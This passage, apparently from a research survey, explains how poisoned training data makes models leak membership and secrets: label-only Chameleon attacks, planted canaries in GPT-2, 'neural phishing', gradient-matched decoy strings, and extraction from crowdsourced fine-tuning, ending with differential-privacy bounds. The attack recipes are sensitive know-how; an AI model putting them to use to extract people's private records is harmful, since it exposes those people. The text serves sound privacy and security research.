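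Tramèr and colleagues contrast this with one of the first uses of MPC, in which two millionaires learn only which of them is richer, which is one bit of information. A millionaire who lies about their wealth can choose what figure to compare with the other's, but still learns only one bit. Nobody knows how to state such a limit for an ordinary neural network, and the poisoning results show that one partner can make the network reveal more through the data they contribute.

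Designers of these protocols already knew about both gaps. *Helen* (2019), which describes a system for jointly training linear models, says that MPC cannot stop a participant from choosing bad data or from inferring information from the finished model. It treats these as separate problems to be solved outside the protocol, and suggests checking that inputs lie within certain ranges and using cross-validation to find partners whose data do not help. A range check would not catch a normal photograph with a wrong label, though cross-validation might. The 2022 work added evidence that a participant who chooses bad data can infer more from the finished model.

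Tramèr and colleagues conclude that their results call into question the relevance of cryptographic guarantees for machine learning. That is fair if someone takes the guarantee as a limit on what the model reveals, but the protocols still prevent a great deal:

- A partner cannot read the other's records. To test membership, they must already have a candidate record or something very like it.
- They cannot see the honest data before choosing the poison, or adjust the poison during training.
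- If the protocol is secure against participants who break the rules, they cannot change the training procedure. This rules out running training in reverse, which made the attack by a dishonest participant in federated learning so effective.
- If the servers also keep the finished model in pieces and answer queries jointly, the partner has only black-box access. If the protocol gives everyone the model, they have its parameters.

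NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* distinguishes *input privacy*, which protects data during training, from *output privacy*, which limits what the finished model reveals. It says a complete system needs both, and that differential privacy is the strongest known form of output privacy. In one design it describes, each participant adds a little noise to their own updates, so the privacy guarantee depends on participants adding it correctly.

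## 2023 to 2024: attacking models that return only a label

An owner can limit what a model reveals by returning only the predicted class. In 2023, Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether poisoning still helps against such a model. They started with a label-only attack that found 1.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they added mislabelled copies of each target, as Tramèr and colleagues had done, that share fell to 0%. By contrast, eight copies per target had raised it from 16.2% to 91.4% when the attacker could read confidence scores. Chaudhari and colleagues traced the failure to adding too many copies (over-poisoning) and designed a new attack, Chameleon, which sets the number of copies separately for each target.

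### How too much poison hides the target

An attacker who sees only labels needs the model to classify the target correctly if it was trained on the target and incorrectly if it was not. In the table's invented example, the target is a photograph of a ship, and the attacker adds copies of it labeled "truck" to the training data. The table shows the model's confidence in "ship" and the label it returns.

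| Mislabelled copies | Real photograph in the training set | Real photograph absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99%, "ship" | 95%, "ship" |
| One | 75%, "ship" | 30%, "truck" |
| Eight | 15%, "truck" | 2%, "truck" |

One poisoned copy makes the label reveal whether the example was in the training set, but with eight copies the model returns "truck" whether or not it was. An attacker who sees the scores can still tell 15% from 2%, but one who sees only labels learns nothing about membership.

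The number of copies needed depends on the target. Another photograph might need three copies before a model that never trained on it changes the label it returns. Chaudhari and colleagues illustrate this with a car and a ship from CIFAR-10, whose scores responded differently to the same number of copies.

### Why earlier label-only attacks made so many false accusations

Label-only attacks before Chameleon included the *gap attack*, which classifies every correctly labelled record as a member, and *decision-boundary attacks*, which use the distance from a record to the nearest point where the model's label changes. To estimate that distance, the attacker starts from an image that the model puts in another class, then moves along the boundary between the classes towards the target image. Each estimate takes about 2,500 queries. A distance above a threshold counts as evidence of membership.

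*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also describes a *transfer attack*. The attacker labels their own data with the victim's answers, trains a shadow model on that data, and tests the target's loss on the shadow model instead of on the victim.

Like attacks with a single loss threshold, decision-boundary attacks wrongly flag easy photographs that the model never trained on. Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, tested such an attack on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 members and non-members. Of the 4.4% of images it ranked most likely to be members, 39% were non-members. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual algorithm failed to find the shortest distance to the decision boundary for more than half of the samples.

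### The three stages of Chameleon

1. The attacker chooses the number of copies. They train eight shadow models without the target and average the models' confidence in its correct label. If the average is above 15%, they add one mislabelled copy and train again. They repeat this until the average falls to 15% or they reach a limit of about six copies.
2. The attacker chooses the queries. They make many altered versions of the target, for example by flipping or cropping it, and keep 64 that unpoisoned shadow models score much like the original.
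3. After the owner has trained the model, the attacker submits these inputs and counts the wrong labels. A low count suggests that the target was in the training set.

The first stage doesn't require models trained on the target, because poison lowers their confidence more slowly. When models trained without the target start to misclassify it, those trained on it will often still get it right. To attack many targets together, the attacker trains 16 models per round, each on a random half of the attacker's data, so that about eight models lack any given target.

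For the second stage, the attacker fits Gaussians to the scores of the target and of each altered version, both for models trained with the target and for models trained without it. They keep a version if its curves are close to the target's in both cases, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, this is

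$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Chaudhari and colleagues allowed a divergence of up to 0.75, which in this simple case means the average scores differ by at most 1.2 standard deviations. Poison shifts the scores of these close versions much as it shifts the target's, but hardly affects those of less similar versions.

Counting wrong labels gives the attacker a graded score, so they can require stronger evidence when they want fewer false positives. The choice of queries mattered more than their number. Increasing the number of queries from 16 to 64 raised the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Relaxing the limit on divergence from 0.25 to 1.75 reduced that share from 23.5% to 17.3%.

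### Results

Chaudhari and colleagues attacked 500 random targets from each of three image datasets, including GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Decision-boundary attack | Chameleon | Average copies per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1.3% | 22.8% | 1.4 |
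| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 3.6% | 52.5% | 0.6 |

The gap attack scores 0% because it flags every non-member that the model classifies correctly and has no threshold to tighten. The comparison favours the decision-boundary attack, since Chaudhari and colleagues used the model's parameters to measure that attack's distances more accurately. Chameleon still found far more members with 64 queries per target, while the decision-boundary attack normally needs about 39 times as many.

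At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Chameleon found 3.1% of members on GTSRB, 8.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.6% on CIFAR-100. The decision-boundary attack found at most 0.08%, which is worse than guessing, so the paper's claimed improvement of up to 370 times means little.

The gap attack's average accuracy also shows how much the models overfitted. It was 50.6% on GTSRB, 57.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, which implies that the models were about 1, 15 and 48 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones. That probably explains the differences in the number of copies. Models often misclassified CIFAR-100 images they had not trained on, and at least 40% of the CIFAR-100 targets needed no poison. The GTSRB result is more relevant to well-trained models because there was almost no overfitting to exploit. Even so, a few copies per target exposed about one member in nine.

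Poisoning lowered accuracy on new images by less than 2%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on all 500 targets added about 700 records to 25,000 clean ones.

Chameleon also worked on other models. On CIFAR-10, it found 29.4% of members when the victim fine-tuned a much larger pre-trained network. On Purchase-100, a table of shopping records, it found 34.8% of members with a small neural network and 45.8% with one that had an extra layer. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize their training data more easily.

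On CIFAR-10, an attacker who poisons the data but sees only labels can find 22.8% of members, compared with 16.2% for one who sees confidence scores but adds no poison. Hiding the scores still greatly reduces the share a poisoner can find, from 91.4% to 22.8%.

### Adaptive and fixed numbers of copies

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran Chameleon on CIFAR-10 with the same number of copies for every target. With the best of the six fixed numbers they tried, the attack identified 8.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 22.9% with adaptive poisoning. But the AUC was 0.76 both with adaptive poisoning and with one copy per target.

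Adapting the number of poisoned copies therefore mainly improves the guesses that the attacker is most confident about, probably because some non-members keep their correct label despite a single copy. All the queries about these records can return the correct label, as they do for the clearest members, and even a few such records are too many when the attacker can accept only 1% false positives. Adaptive poisoning adds copies until models trained without these records misclassify them too.

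The attacker can also set the confidence threshold too low. Thresholds between 10% and 25% worked well, but a threshold near zero required so many copies that even models trained on the target misclassified it.

### Why success rises and then falls

In an appendix, Chaudhari and colleagues derive the best possible attack for someone who sees one predicted label. They make three main assumptions:

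- Each additional training error makes a model less likely by a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, where a small $\tau$ means that training tolerates few errors.
- Before training, no set of parameters is more likely than any other.
- The model's answer for the target depends only on the target's own record, if present, and its mislabelled copies. Other training records have no effect.

Suppose that there are $C$ classes and $k$ copies with the same wrong label, and let $m$ be 1 if the target is in the training set and 0 if not. A model that gives the correct label gets the $k$ copies wrong. One that gives the poisoned label gets only the real record wrong, if it is there, and one that gives any other label gets all of them wrong. The probability of the correct label is therefore

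$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(k-m)/\tau} + (C-2)\,e^{-m/\tau}}.$$

Chaudhari and colleagues used ten classes and $\tau = 0.5$, so each additional error makes a model 7.4 times less likely. Their formulas give these values:

| Copies | Correct label if target present | Correct label if target absent | Ratio | Most members found at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 22.5% |
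| 1 | 32% | 6.1% | 5.3 | 26.6% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 1.6% | 6.7 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.24% | 7.3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 7.4 | 5.2% |

Each copy makes a correct label stronger evidence of membership, as the rising ratio shows, but also makes correct labels rarer. With one copy, correct labels are still common enough for the attacker to rely on them alone. With two, flagging every target that gets a correct label gives a false-positive rate of only 1.6%, when 5% is allowed. To use the remaining 3.4 points, the attacker has to guess at random among the targets that get wrong labels. By four copies, the attack is hardly better than guessing.

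The best number of copies therefore depends on how many false positives the attacker will accept. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same formulas give two as the best number. The attack would then find 6.7% of members, compared with 5.3% with one copy.

Chameleon with a fixed number of copies showed a similar rise and fall on CIFAR-10, but the theory is too crude to predict success rates. The theory ignores everything the model learns from other images, so it implies that an unpoisoned model classifies a new image correctly only 10% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail without poison. The first assumption also resembles the one that Suri and colleagues showed to be wrong for stochastic gradient descent. Still, the analysis explains why over-poisoning hurts an attacker who sees only labels.

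### The cost of shadow models

Chameleon needs fewer queries because it does more computation in advance. On CIFAR-10, the full attack trained 80 shadow models in 107 minutes on one graphics card, and querying then took about a second. A smaller version with 16 models took 21 minutes and found 15.8% of members. The decision-boundary attack needed no shadow models, but it took 29 minutes for the same 500 targets and found 1.1% of members.

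These models were small. The attacker must train most of them before contributing any poison, because the attacker uses them to decide how much to add. For a large model, that could take too much compute. Tramèr and colleagues could attack without shadow models by adding 16 copies of each target, but that would be too many for a label-only attack. Chaudhari and colleagues leave open how to choose the amount of poison without shadow models, and how to make label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates without poison.

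### Later attacks, with and without poison

Later researchers made progress on the second problem by judging each target against models that had not trained on it. Peng and colleagues seek the same effect as Chameleon, but alter the query instead of the training set. They use surrogate models to change an image just enough that a model that never trained on the original should misclassify it, then send the altered image to the victim model once. If the model still gives the right label, they call the original a member. On CIFAR-100, this found 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while earlier label-only attacks found at most 2.7%.

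The alteration also has to suit the target. When Peng and colleagues made the same large change to every CIFAR-10 image, the victim model misclassified nearly all members and non-members, much as it does after over-poisoning.

In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) move each image towards a plain white one in equal steps and record when the label changes. They do the same with 256 shadow models trained without the image and compare the results. On CIFAR-10, the attack found between 1.6% and 2.9% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, depending on the model, while earlier attacks found at most 0.34%. Their attack needed 30 to 50 queries per target, plus 20,000 initial queries to label the shadow models' training data.

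Those victim models overfitted heavily, with accuracies of 99% to 100% on training images and 66% to 76% on new ones. On two traffic-sign models with gaps of 7 and 8 points between the two accuracies, the attack found 0.16% and 0.68%. Chameleon found 3.1% on the same dataset, where the gap was about 1 point. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that poison helps most when a model generalises well and leaks little to a passive attacker.

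Other research has tried to reduce the number of queries. *You Only Query Once* sends one specially designed input per target, but Li and colleagues found that it identified less than 0.2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. *LoMime* (2026) develops the idea behind the transfer attack: the attacker uses label queries to build a copy of the victim once, then tests any number of records on the copy. Its average accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of a direct attack on the victim, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable an attack's confident guesses are.

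When the private records are examples in a model's prompt, the attacker can add poison gradually and see when the predicted label changes, whereas an attacker using Chameleon has to predict that point before the owner trains the model. In one experiment in *TabPATE*, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of a record until the label changes, and treats the number needed as evidence of membership. Members need more copies because the real record in the prompt supports the correct label. At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack found 29.7% of members on average, compared with 1.4% for a label-only attack without poison.

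Auditors can also combine poisoning with label-only access. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) proposes planting backdoor records with correct labels, so that an auditor can later test for membership from predicted classes alone. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data.

For language models, "label-only" means that the attacker sees generated text but no word probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older label-only attacks did little better than guessing in most of its tests. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a newer method, PETAL, which estimates the missing probabilities from how close the model's words are in meaning to those of the tested text. The 2026 paper itself studies the broader question of whether the training data included a particular entity, rather than one exact passage.

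## 2022 to 2026: extracting secrets from language models

A language model learns from unlabelled text by predicting each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so each token acts as a label for the text before it. Instead of a mislabelled copy, an attacker can therefore contribute a familiar piece of text with a false continuation.

There is also more to gain. Membership inference reveals one bit, while a random nine-digit number contains about 30.

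### Secret numbers in GPT-2

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on small versions of GPT-2 trained on about three million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They planted random six-digit numbers in the articles, each after a passage of 125 tokens (about 500 characters) that the attacker knows. To attack a model, they entered the passage followed by each of the million possible numbers and ranked the numbers by loss. They planted 45 numbers in the training data of each of 45 models and averaged the exposure, which is the number of bits by which access to a model narrows the search.

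Without poison, this simple ranking averaged 3.1 bits. Random guessing would average about 1.4 bits, because a few lucky ranks score very high. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing averages with that baseline. The ranking did badly because any language model assigns higher probability to some numbers, such as 123456, than to a random secret.

An attacker can correct for this with shadow models trained on similar text without the secret. Let $f(x,c)$ be the probability that the victim's model gives to the passage $x$ followed by the candidate $c$, and let $g_1, \dots, g_N$ be the shadow models. The corrected score is

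$$\log f(x,c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log g_i(x,c).$$

Every model gives 123456 a fairly high probability, so its corrected score is low, while the true secret scores high because only the victim's model gives it a raised probability. Using two shadow models increased the average exposure to 7.1 bits, and adding more increased it to 7.4 bits.

### Unusual contexts and false continuations

Tramèr and colleagues then tested two kinds of poison. In *prefix poisoning*, the attacker chooses the text that comes just before the secret. They might supply the form that users fill in with their details. They might also message the victim shortly before the victim writes something secret, since developers often join all of a user's text together for training.

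Secrets were more exposed when they followed computer code, random tokens or a sequence of tokens chosen to be as unlikely as possible. Text in other languages, such as Chinese and Russian, did not increase exposure, and neither did a highly predictable sequence. The model predicted the next token badly in the contexts that worked, so the secret became part of an outlier.

In *suffix poisoning*, the attacker knows the context but cannot choose it. They add many copies of it to the training data, each followed by a string of zeros. The model learns to predict zeros and gives every other number a very low probability, so the one genuine record with the true number has more influence. This is the closest equivalent of mislabelled copies.

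The table gives the average exposure for each combination, with 64 poisoned copies where the attacker used false continuations.

| Attack | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Ranking by loss, no poison | 3.1 bits |
| Poison, no shadow models | 7.3 bits |
| Shadow models, no poison | 7.4 bits |
| Shadow models and false continuations | 9.2 bits |
| Shadow models, false continuations and a chosen context | 11.4 bits |

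Poisoning thus helped about as much as shadow models. When both kinds of poison were combined with shadow models, the median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230, and the share of secrets found within 100 guesses rose from 10% to 42%.

Much of that gain depends on choosing the context. False continuations alone added 1.8 bits, which reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. Choosing the context added another 2.2 bits, or a factor of about 4.6, but few attackers could control the text that comes before a victim's secret.

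The 64 copies for one secret amounted to 0.3% of the training text. Each model contained 45 secrets, and poisoning the context of every one would have added about 12% to that text.

This attack also needs a short list of possible secrets, the model's probabilities for all of them, and a way to check a few hundred guesses. Asking the poisoned model to continue the passage would probably produce zeros. Later attacks try to make the model write out the secret.

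### Teaching a model to memorize

In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes a language model on its employees' emails and other internal documents. One document contains a secret, such as a credit card number. The attacker doesn't know the number or, in most versions of the attack, the exact text before it. The attack, called *neural phishing*, has three stages.

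1. The attacker writes short texts that resemble the context in which the secret might appear, ends each with a made-up number, and gets them into the training data.
2. The company fine-tunes the model on its own data, which includes the secret.
3. The attacker enters text like the secret's context and reads what the model writes next.

The poison is meant to train the model to memorize numbers in such contexts, so that it will memorize the real one after seeing it only once or twice.

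In most experiments, the target model was Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Enron emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that appeared twice, 100 training steps apart. An attempt counted as a success only if the model wrote all 12 digits correctly, which never happened without poisoning.

| Text that the attacker puts before the false numbers | Share of secrets extracted |
|---|---|
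| Random sentences unrelated to the secret's context | About 10%, with 50 poisoned texts |
| A biography of Alexander Hamilton, when the secret follows a biography of an invented person | About 40% |
| The exact text before the secret | About two thirds, with 25 poisoned texts |

The attacker in the second row knows only that the secret follows a description of some person. They can ask a chatbot for a biography of a historical figure, such as Hamilton, and add "social security number is not:" and some digits. Making the biography more like the real context did not reliably help. A biography of an unnamed man was closer to the real context than Hamilton's by two standard measures of text similarity, but it worked no better.

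In these tests, the attacker still entered the true context when extracting the secret. Panda and colleagues then replaced the name, age, employer, city and other details in the query with random ones, so the attacker no longer needed to know the true context. The success rate rose, and the best rates in the study reached 80%. The abstract reports lower rates, above 10% and at times as high as 50%.

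The result with altered details is useful to an attacker, but if the model outputs the number regardless of the name in the query, the attacker cannot tell whose number it is. This hardly matters when the data contain only one secret. In another experiment, with ten secrets, the attacker could extract about five, but had near-exact knowledge of each secret's context and used 100 poisoned texts per secret.

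Over-poisoning occurs here too. The poisoned texts all ended in the same false digits, and when there were too many texts, the model memorized those digits and wrote them instead of the secret. Panda and colleagues remedied this by putting the word "not" before the false digits. The attack's success then kept rising up to 500 poisoned texts, the most they tried.

Longer secrets were harder to extract. The model produced at most 1% of 21-digit numbers that appeared once, but nearly 20% of those that appeared twice. Larger models were more vulnerable across the three sizes tested, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Panda and colleagues expect much larger models to be even more vulnerable, though they could not test any.

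### When the model sees the poison and the secret

The timing of the poison limits neural phishing more than the attacker's knowledge does. In all the experiments, the model trained on the poison before the secret. Training on similar poison after the secret may make the model forget the secret.

An attacker could meet this condition by poisoning the web pages used to pre-train a model, long before a company fine-tunes it. To test this, Panda and colleagues added 50 poisoned texts, trained the model for 10,000 steps on clean text, and then trained it on the secret. The attack extracted almost 10% of secrets from a model poisoned after it had finished pre-training, and about 30% from one poisoned a third of the way through pre-training.

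The secret itself fades much faster. After 400 further steps on clean data, the model could often still write out the number, but after 1,000 steps, or about 64,000 examples, the success rate was zero. If a company trains on a large collection of documents only once, an attacker who waits for the finished model could expect to recover only secrets that appeared near the end of training. Repeated passes would refresh the model's memory of earlier ones.

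This problem does not affect most of the reported rates, because Panda and colleagues saved computation by letting the attacker query the model after every training step. A customer of a finished service could not do that. But the forgetting may be less severe with several secrets. In the experiment with ten, the attacker still had a better than 20% chance of extracting at least one after 4,000 clean steps, but extracted none after 10,000.

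### Raising the loss around a secret

In June 2026, Al Mamun and colleagues proposed a different way to make a model memorize a number it would otherwise learn only weakly. They picture the model's loss as a landscape over all the numbers that could follow a given context, with lower loss at the numbers the model considers likely. When the owner trains the model on the real record, the loss on the secret number falls. The attacker supplies *decoys*, which are false numbers in the same context, and tries to raise the loss on them. These two changes are supposed to leave a narrow pit at the secret, so that the model writes only that number.

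They tested several versions, and the strongest requires more than poisoned data. In that version, the attacker also changes the training procedure, so that the model minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{honest records}} \mathcal{L} \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. The minus sign makes training push the loss on decoys up. With 100 secrets in the training data, the nine poisoned models each gave at least 99 of them a probability above 0.5. Clean models did so for at most one.

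Al Mamun and colleagues also measured the loss at the secret divided by the average loss at the decoys. In successful attacks this ratio was mostly between 0.01 and 0.06, which they take as confirmation that the attack works by creating a pit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because successful extraction by itself explains part of the pattern. A model that assigns equal probability to all nine-digit numbers has a loss of $9 \ln 10$, or about 20.7, on each of them. If it then learns to give the secret a probability of 0.5, its loss there falls to 0.69 and the ratio is 0.03, even if nobody has raised the loss on any other number.

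### The version that uses only data

The attacker wants each decoy to raise the model's loss on a false number, but ordinary training does the opposite. Training on a record that reads "SSN number for Alice is" followed by a false number lowers the loss on that number. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore put a short string of tokens in front of each decoy, chosen so that training on the whole record raises the loss on the false number when it follows the usual context without the string. Roughly, the model learns to write the false number after the added string and to avoid it otherwise.

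To find such a string, the attacker compares gradients. Let $x$ be the context, $s'$ the false number and $q$ the added string. Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\mathcal{L}(s' \mid x)$ would raise the loss on the false number. Ordinary training moves them against the gradient of whatever record it is using. The attacker therefore looks for a string that makes the poisoned record's gradient point the opposite way:

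$$q^* = \arg\min_q \Big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(s' \mid q, x),\; -\nabla \mathcal{L}(s' \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. Since the attacker cannot see the victim's parameters, they calculate the gradients on a *surrogate*, their own stand-in model. They search over continuous numbers instead of words, then replace each result with the nearest real token. The procedure does not require the string to be readable, so it may well look like gibberish.

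The table shows the results for 100 secrets. The clean models come from the tests of the stronger version, which used the same secrets and data.

| Model | Clean model: probability above 0.5 | Poisoned model: above 0.1 | Poisoned model: above 0.3 | Poisoned model: above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0% | 92% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 0% | 94% | 74% | 57% |
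| GPT-Neo (125 million) | 0% | 95% | 76% | 60% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0% | 98% | 79% | 64% |
| OPT (250 million) | 0% | 100% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

An attacker who asks twice has at least a 75% chance of seeing a secret whose probability is above 0.5. Al Mamun and colleagues summarize the results as 86% leakage, which is the average of the column for probabilities above 0.3. On three models that take both images and text, the attack gave between 83% and 90% of secrets a probability above 0.5. Average scores on six standard tests of language models changed by less than two percentage points.

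Larger models appear more vulnerable, as in the phishing experiments, but the models compared also differed in training method and data. Only adapters were trained for the Llama models, using a different dataset of about 51,000 questions and answers. With 100 decoys for each of 100 secrets, the poison would have made up about a sixth of their training records.

The figure of 100 decoys comes from a test with one secret in GPT-2 Small. The model gave the secret a probability of 0.09 with 50 decoys and 0.44 with 100. With 500 or 1,000, the attack became weaker again, presumably because so many decoys raised the loss on the secret as well. Since the test covered only one secret and a few decoy counts, 100 is only a rough guide. Al Mamun and colleagues also report different clean probabilities for the same secret in the same type of model, 0.07 in one test and 0.002 or 0.003 in others.

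They show that the loss on nearby numbers rose during ordinary training, as the method intends, but they don't report how closely the gradients matched or how well plain decoys without the added string would have worked. A comparison with plain decoys would be valuable because Tramèr and colleagues found that varying the false continuation made their attack less effective, and these decoys all have different numbers.

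### What the data-only attacker has to know

Al Mamun and colleagues emphasize that their attacker never sees the secret, but the attacker does know nearly everything around it. In the image tests, that includes a patient's whole medical form except the secret. Neural phishing worked even when the attacker had a much vaguer idea of the context, though it succeeded less often.

The attacker also needs a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model. This is realistic if a company fine-tunes a well-known open model and says which one, but less so if it keeps its choice secret. The paper contains no test with a mismatched surrogate, and a string chosen to reverse one model's gradient might not reverse another's.

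The victim models also made 20 passes over their data, so they trained on each secret 20 times. Repetition alone does not explain the results, since clean models trained for equally long leaked almost nothing at the 0.5 threshold. But the decoys also had 20 passes to take effect, and it is unclear how well the attack would work on a model trained for only two or three.

The decoys raise a more basic doubt. They are formally defined as numbers drawn from the neighbourhood of the secret, meaning those that differ from it in at most a set number of digits. If that limit were small, only someone who knew the secret could construct the decoys, and anyone who had them could recover the secret by taking the most common digit in each position.

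The descriptions of the attack suggest that this did not happen, because they say the attacker fills the secret field with random numbers. Such decoys are almost never close to the secret. Only 2,997 of the billion nine-digit numbers differ from a given one in one or two digits, so a set of 100 random decoys has about a 0.03% chance of containing any of them.

The definition and the descriptions agree only if the neighbourhood includes nearly every number of the right length. The attacker then needs no knowledge of the secret, but the picture of a pit with raised ground close around it becomes misleading. The decoys would have to work by making the model assign lower probability to random numbers in that context generally. Al Mamun and colleagues do not state the limit or the distribution they used in the data-only experiments. They probably drew the decoys without using the secret, but only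 their code or a repetition of the experiment could confirm this.

All these studies used planted secrets, as is usual in such tests. *Unmasking the Secret Code* cautions that it is unclear what recovering planted records implies about how vulnerable other records are.

### Extracting text the attacker cannot describe

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attacker who knows far less. A company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from its users, and one user wants the questions that others contributed. This attacker knows only the subject of the questions, such as mathematics, and not how any question begins or which model the company started from. They see only the text that the fine-tuned model generates.

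Each poisoned contribution contains two exchanges. In the first, a user asks an ordinary mathematics question and receives the answer. In the second, a user requests a question on a topic such as linear algebra, and the reply is the question from the first exchange. The model learns to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data, including other people's. The attacker later sends requests on a few hundred topics and collects an average of about 100 replies per topic, using a surrogate model, which need not resemble the victim's, to concentrate on the topics that yield the least predictable replies.

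This poison seems to make it easier for the attacker to access what the model has already stored during ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike decoys, it does not single out any record for memorization.

The honest data was 5,040 question-and-answer pairs, and the models trained on them three times. With 50 poisoned records, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-14B reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%, or roughly 120 questions to 445. On a different dataset of mathematics and coding problems, the share for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. These were among the attack's best results. On the same mathematics and coding dataset, 100 poisoned records raised the share for Qwen2.5-7B only from 1.19% to 1.28%.

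These rates are far below those for social security numbers, but the task is harder because the attacker starts without a context to complete. The targets were also real records from the datasets, not planted ones. However, Furukawa and Oprea identified the successes by comparing the replies with the training data. A real attacker would have tens of thousands of replies and no training data to check them against.

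The attacker in the main tests also had an advantage, because their poisoned questions came from the same dataset as the unpoisoned ones. Furukawa and Oprea therefore tried a weaker attacker, who only chats with the company's existing assistant and lets it write both the questions and the answers. The near-verbatim rate still rose for every model and dataset, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

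Poisoning added little for an attacker who wanted to copy the model's abilities. Furukawa and Oprea trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on extracted questions and the victim's answers. On a common measure of overlap with the correct answers, the copy scored 30.3 without poisoning and 31.0 with it, compared with 24.0 for the original model before fine-tuning.

How the company fine-tunes its model also affects the attack. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Some developers calculate the loss only on the answers, so the model receives the questions as input but is not trained to predict them. Training on the answers alone reduced the near-verbatim leakage of questions, although poisoning still increased it in most of the tests. A secret in a user's question would presumably gain some protection too, while one in an answer would not. *Unmasking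 the Secret Code* recommends that auditors test models trained with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a substitute.

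## Defences and the dispute over differential privacy

A general defence against these attacks has to limit how much any single record can change the model, whatever the record contains. Differential privacy sets such a limit mathematically, although one group claimed in 2026 that its attack on language models works despite this protection. Less demanding defences reduce a record's effect without a proven limit, try to remove the poisoned records, or keep them separate from the clean data.

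### The limit on membership inference

DP-SGD satisfies a slightly looser form of differential privacy than the basic one. It has a second parameter, delta, which is usually 0.00001 or less. Let $D$ be a training set without the target $z$, $\mathcal{T}$ the training algorithm, and $S$ any set of possible trained models. The definition requires that

$$\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D \cup \{z\}) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D) \in S] + \delta.$$

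Now let $S$ be the set of models that lead a particular attacker to say "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

$$\text{true-positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

If delta is negligible and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they can find at most 0.27% of members when epsilon is 1, and at most 5.5% when it is 4. When epsilon is 10, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000 and the formula gives a limit above 100%. Applying the same definition to the models that lead the attacker to say "non-member" lowers the limit to 99.995%, which is still too high to be useful.

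The argument holds however the attacker reaches a verdict, whether by reading the parameters, training a thousand shadow models or sending a million queries. It also covers poisoning, because the definition must hold for every $D$, and the poison is part of $D$. The attacker contributes the same mislabelled copies whether or not the owner's data includes the target, so the copies appear on both sides of the inequality.

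Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy also protects poisoned datasets, though they did not test their attacks against it. With eight mislabelled copies of each target, they identified 59% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 4 would cut that share at least tenfold at the same false-positive rate.

Differential privacy also limits extraction, by similar reasoning. Suppose one training record contains a random secret with $N$ possible values, and the attacker makes $k$ guesses. A model trained without that record contains no information about the secret, so the guesses succeed with probability $k/N$. Training on the record can raise this probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}k/N + \delta$. For one guess at a nine-digit number with an epsilon of 10, the limit is about 0.002% plus delta. An epsilon too large to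 be useful against membership inference can therefore still protect a long random number.

### Repeated records and global properties

The limit applies to one record at a time. If an employee emails a card number to five colleagues and they all quote the message in their replies, the number is in six records. Removing one record can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so removing all six can change them by up to $e^{6\varepsilon}$, and the delta term grows as well. With an epsilon of 1, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives could detect the message up to 40% of the time, compared with 0.27% if it were in only one record.

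A poisoner cannot weaken the limit by adding their own copies, because those copies are in the training set whether or not the target record is. Repeated passes over the data do not weaken it either, because the calculation of epsilon for DP-SGD already counts them. An owner can also make the limit cover everything one person contributes, not just one record. This usually requires more noise and would still not cover the copies in the colleagues' emails.

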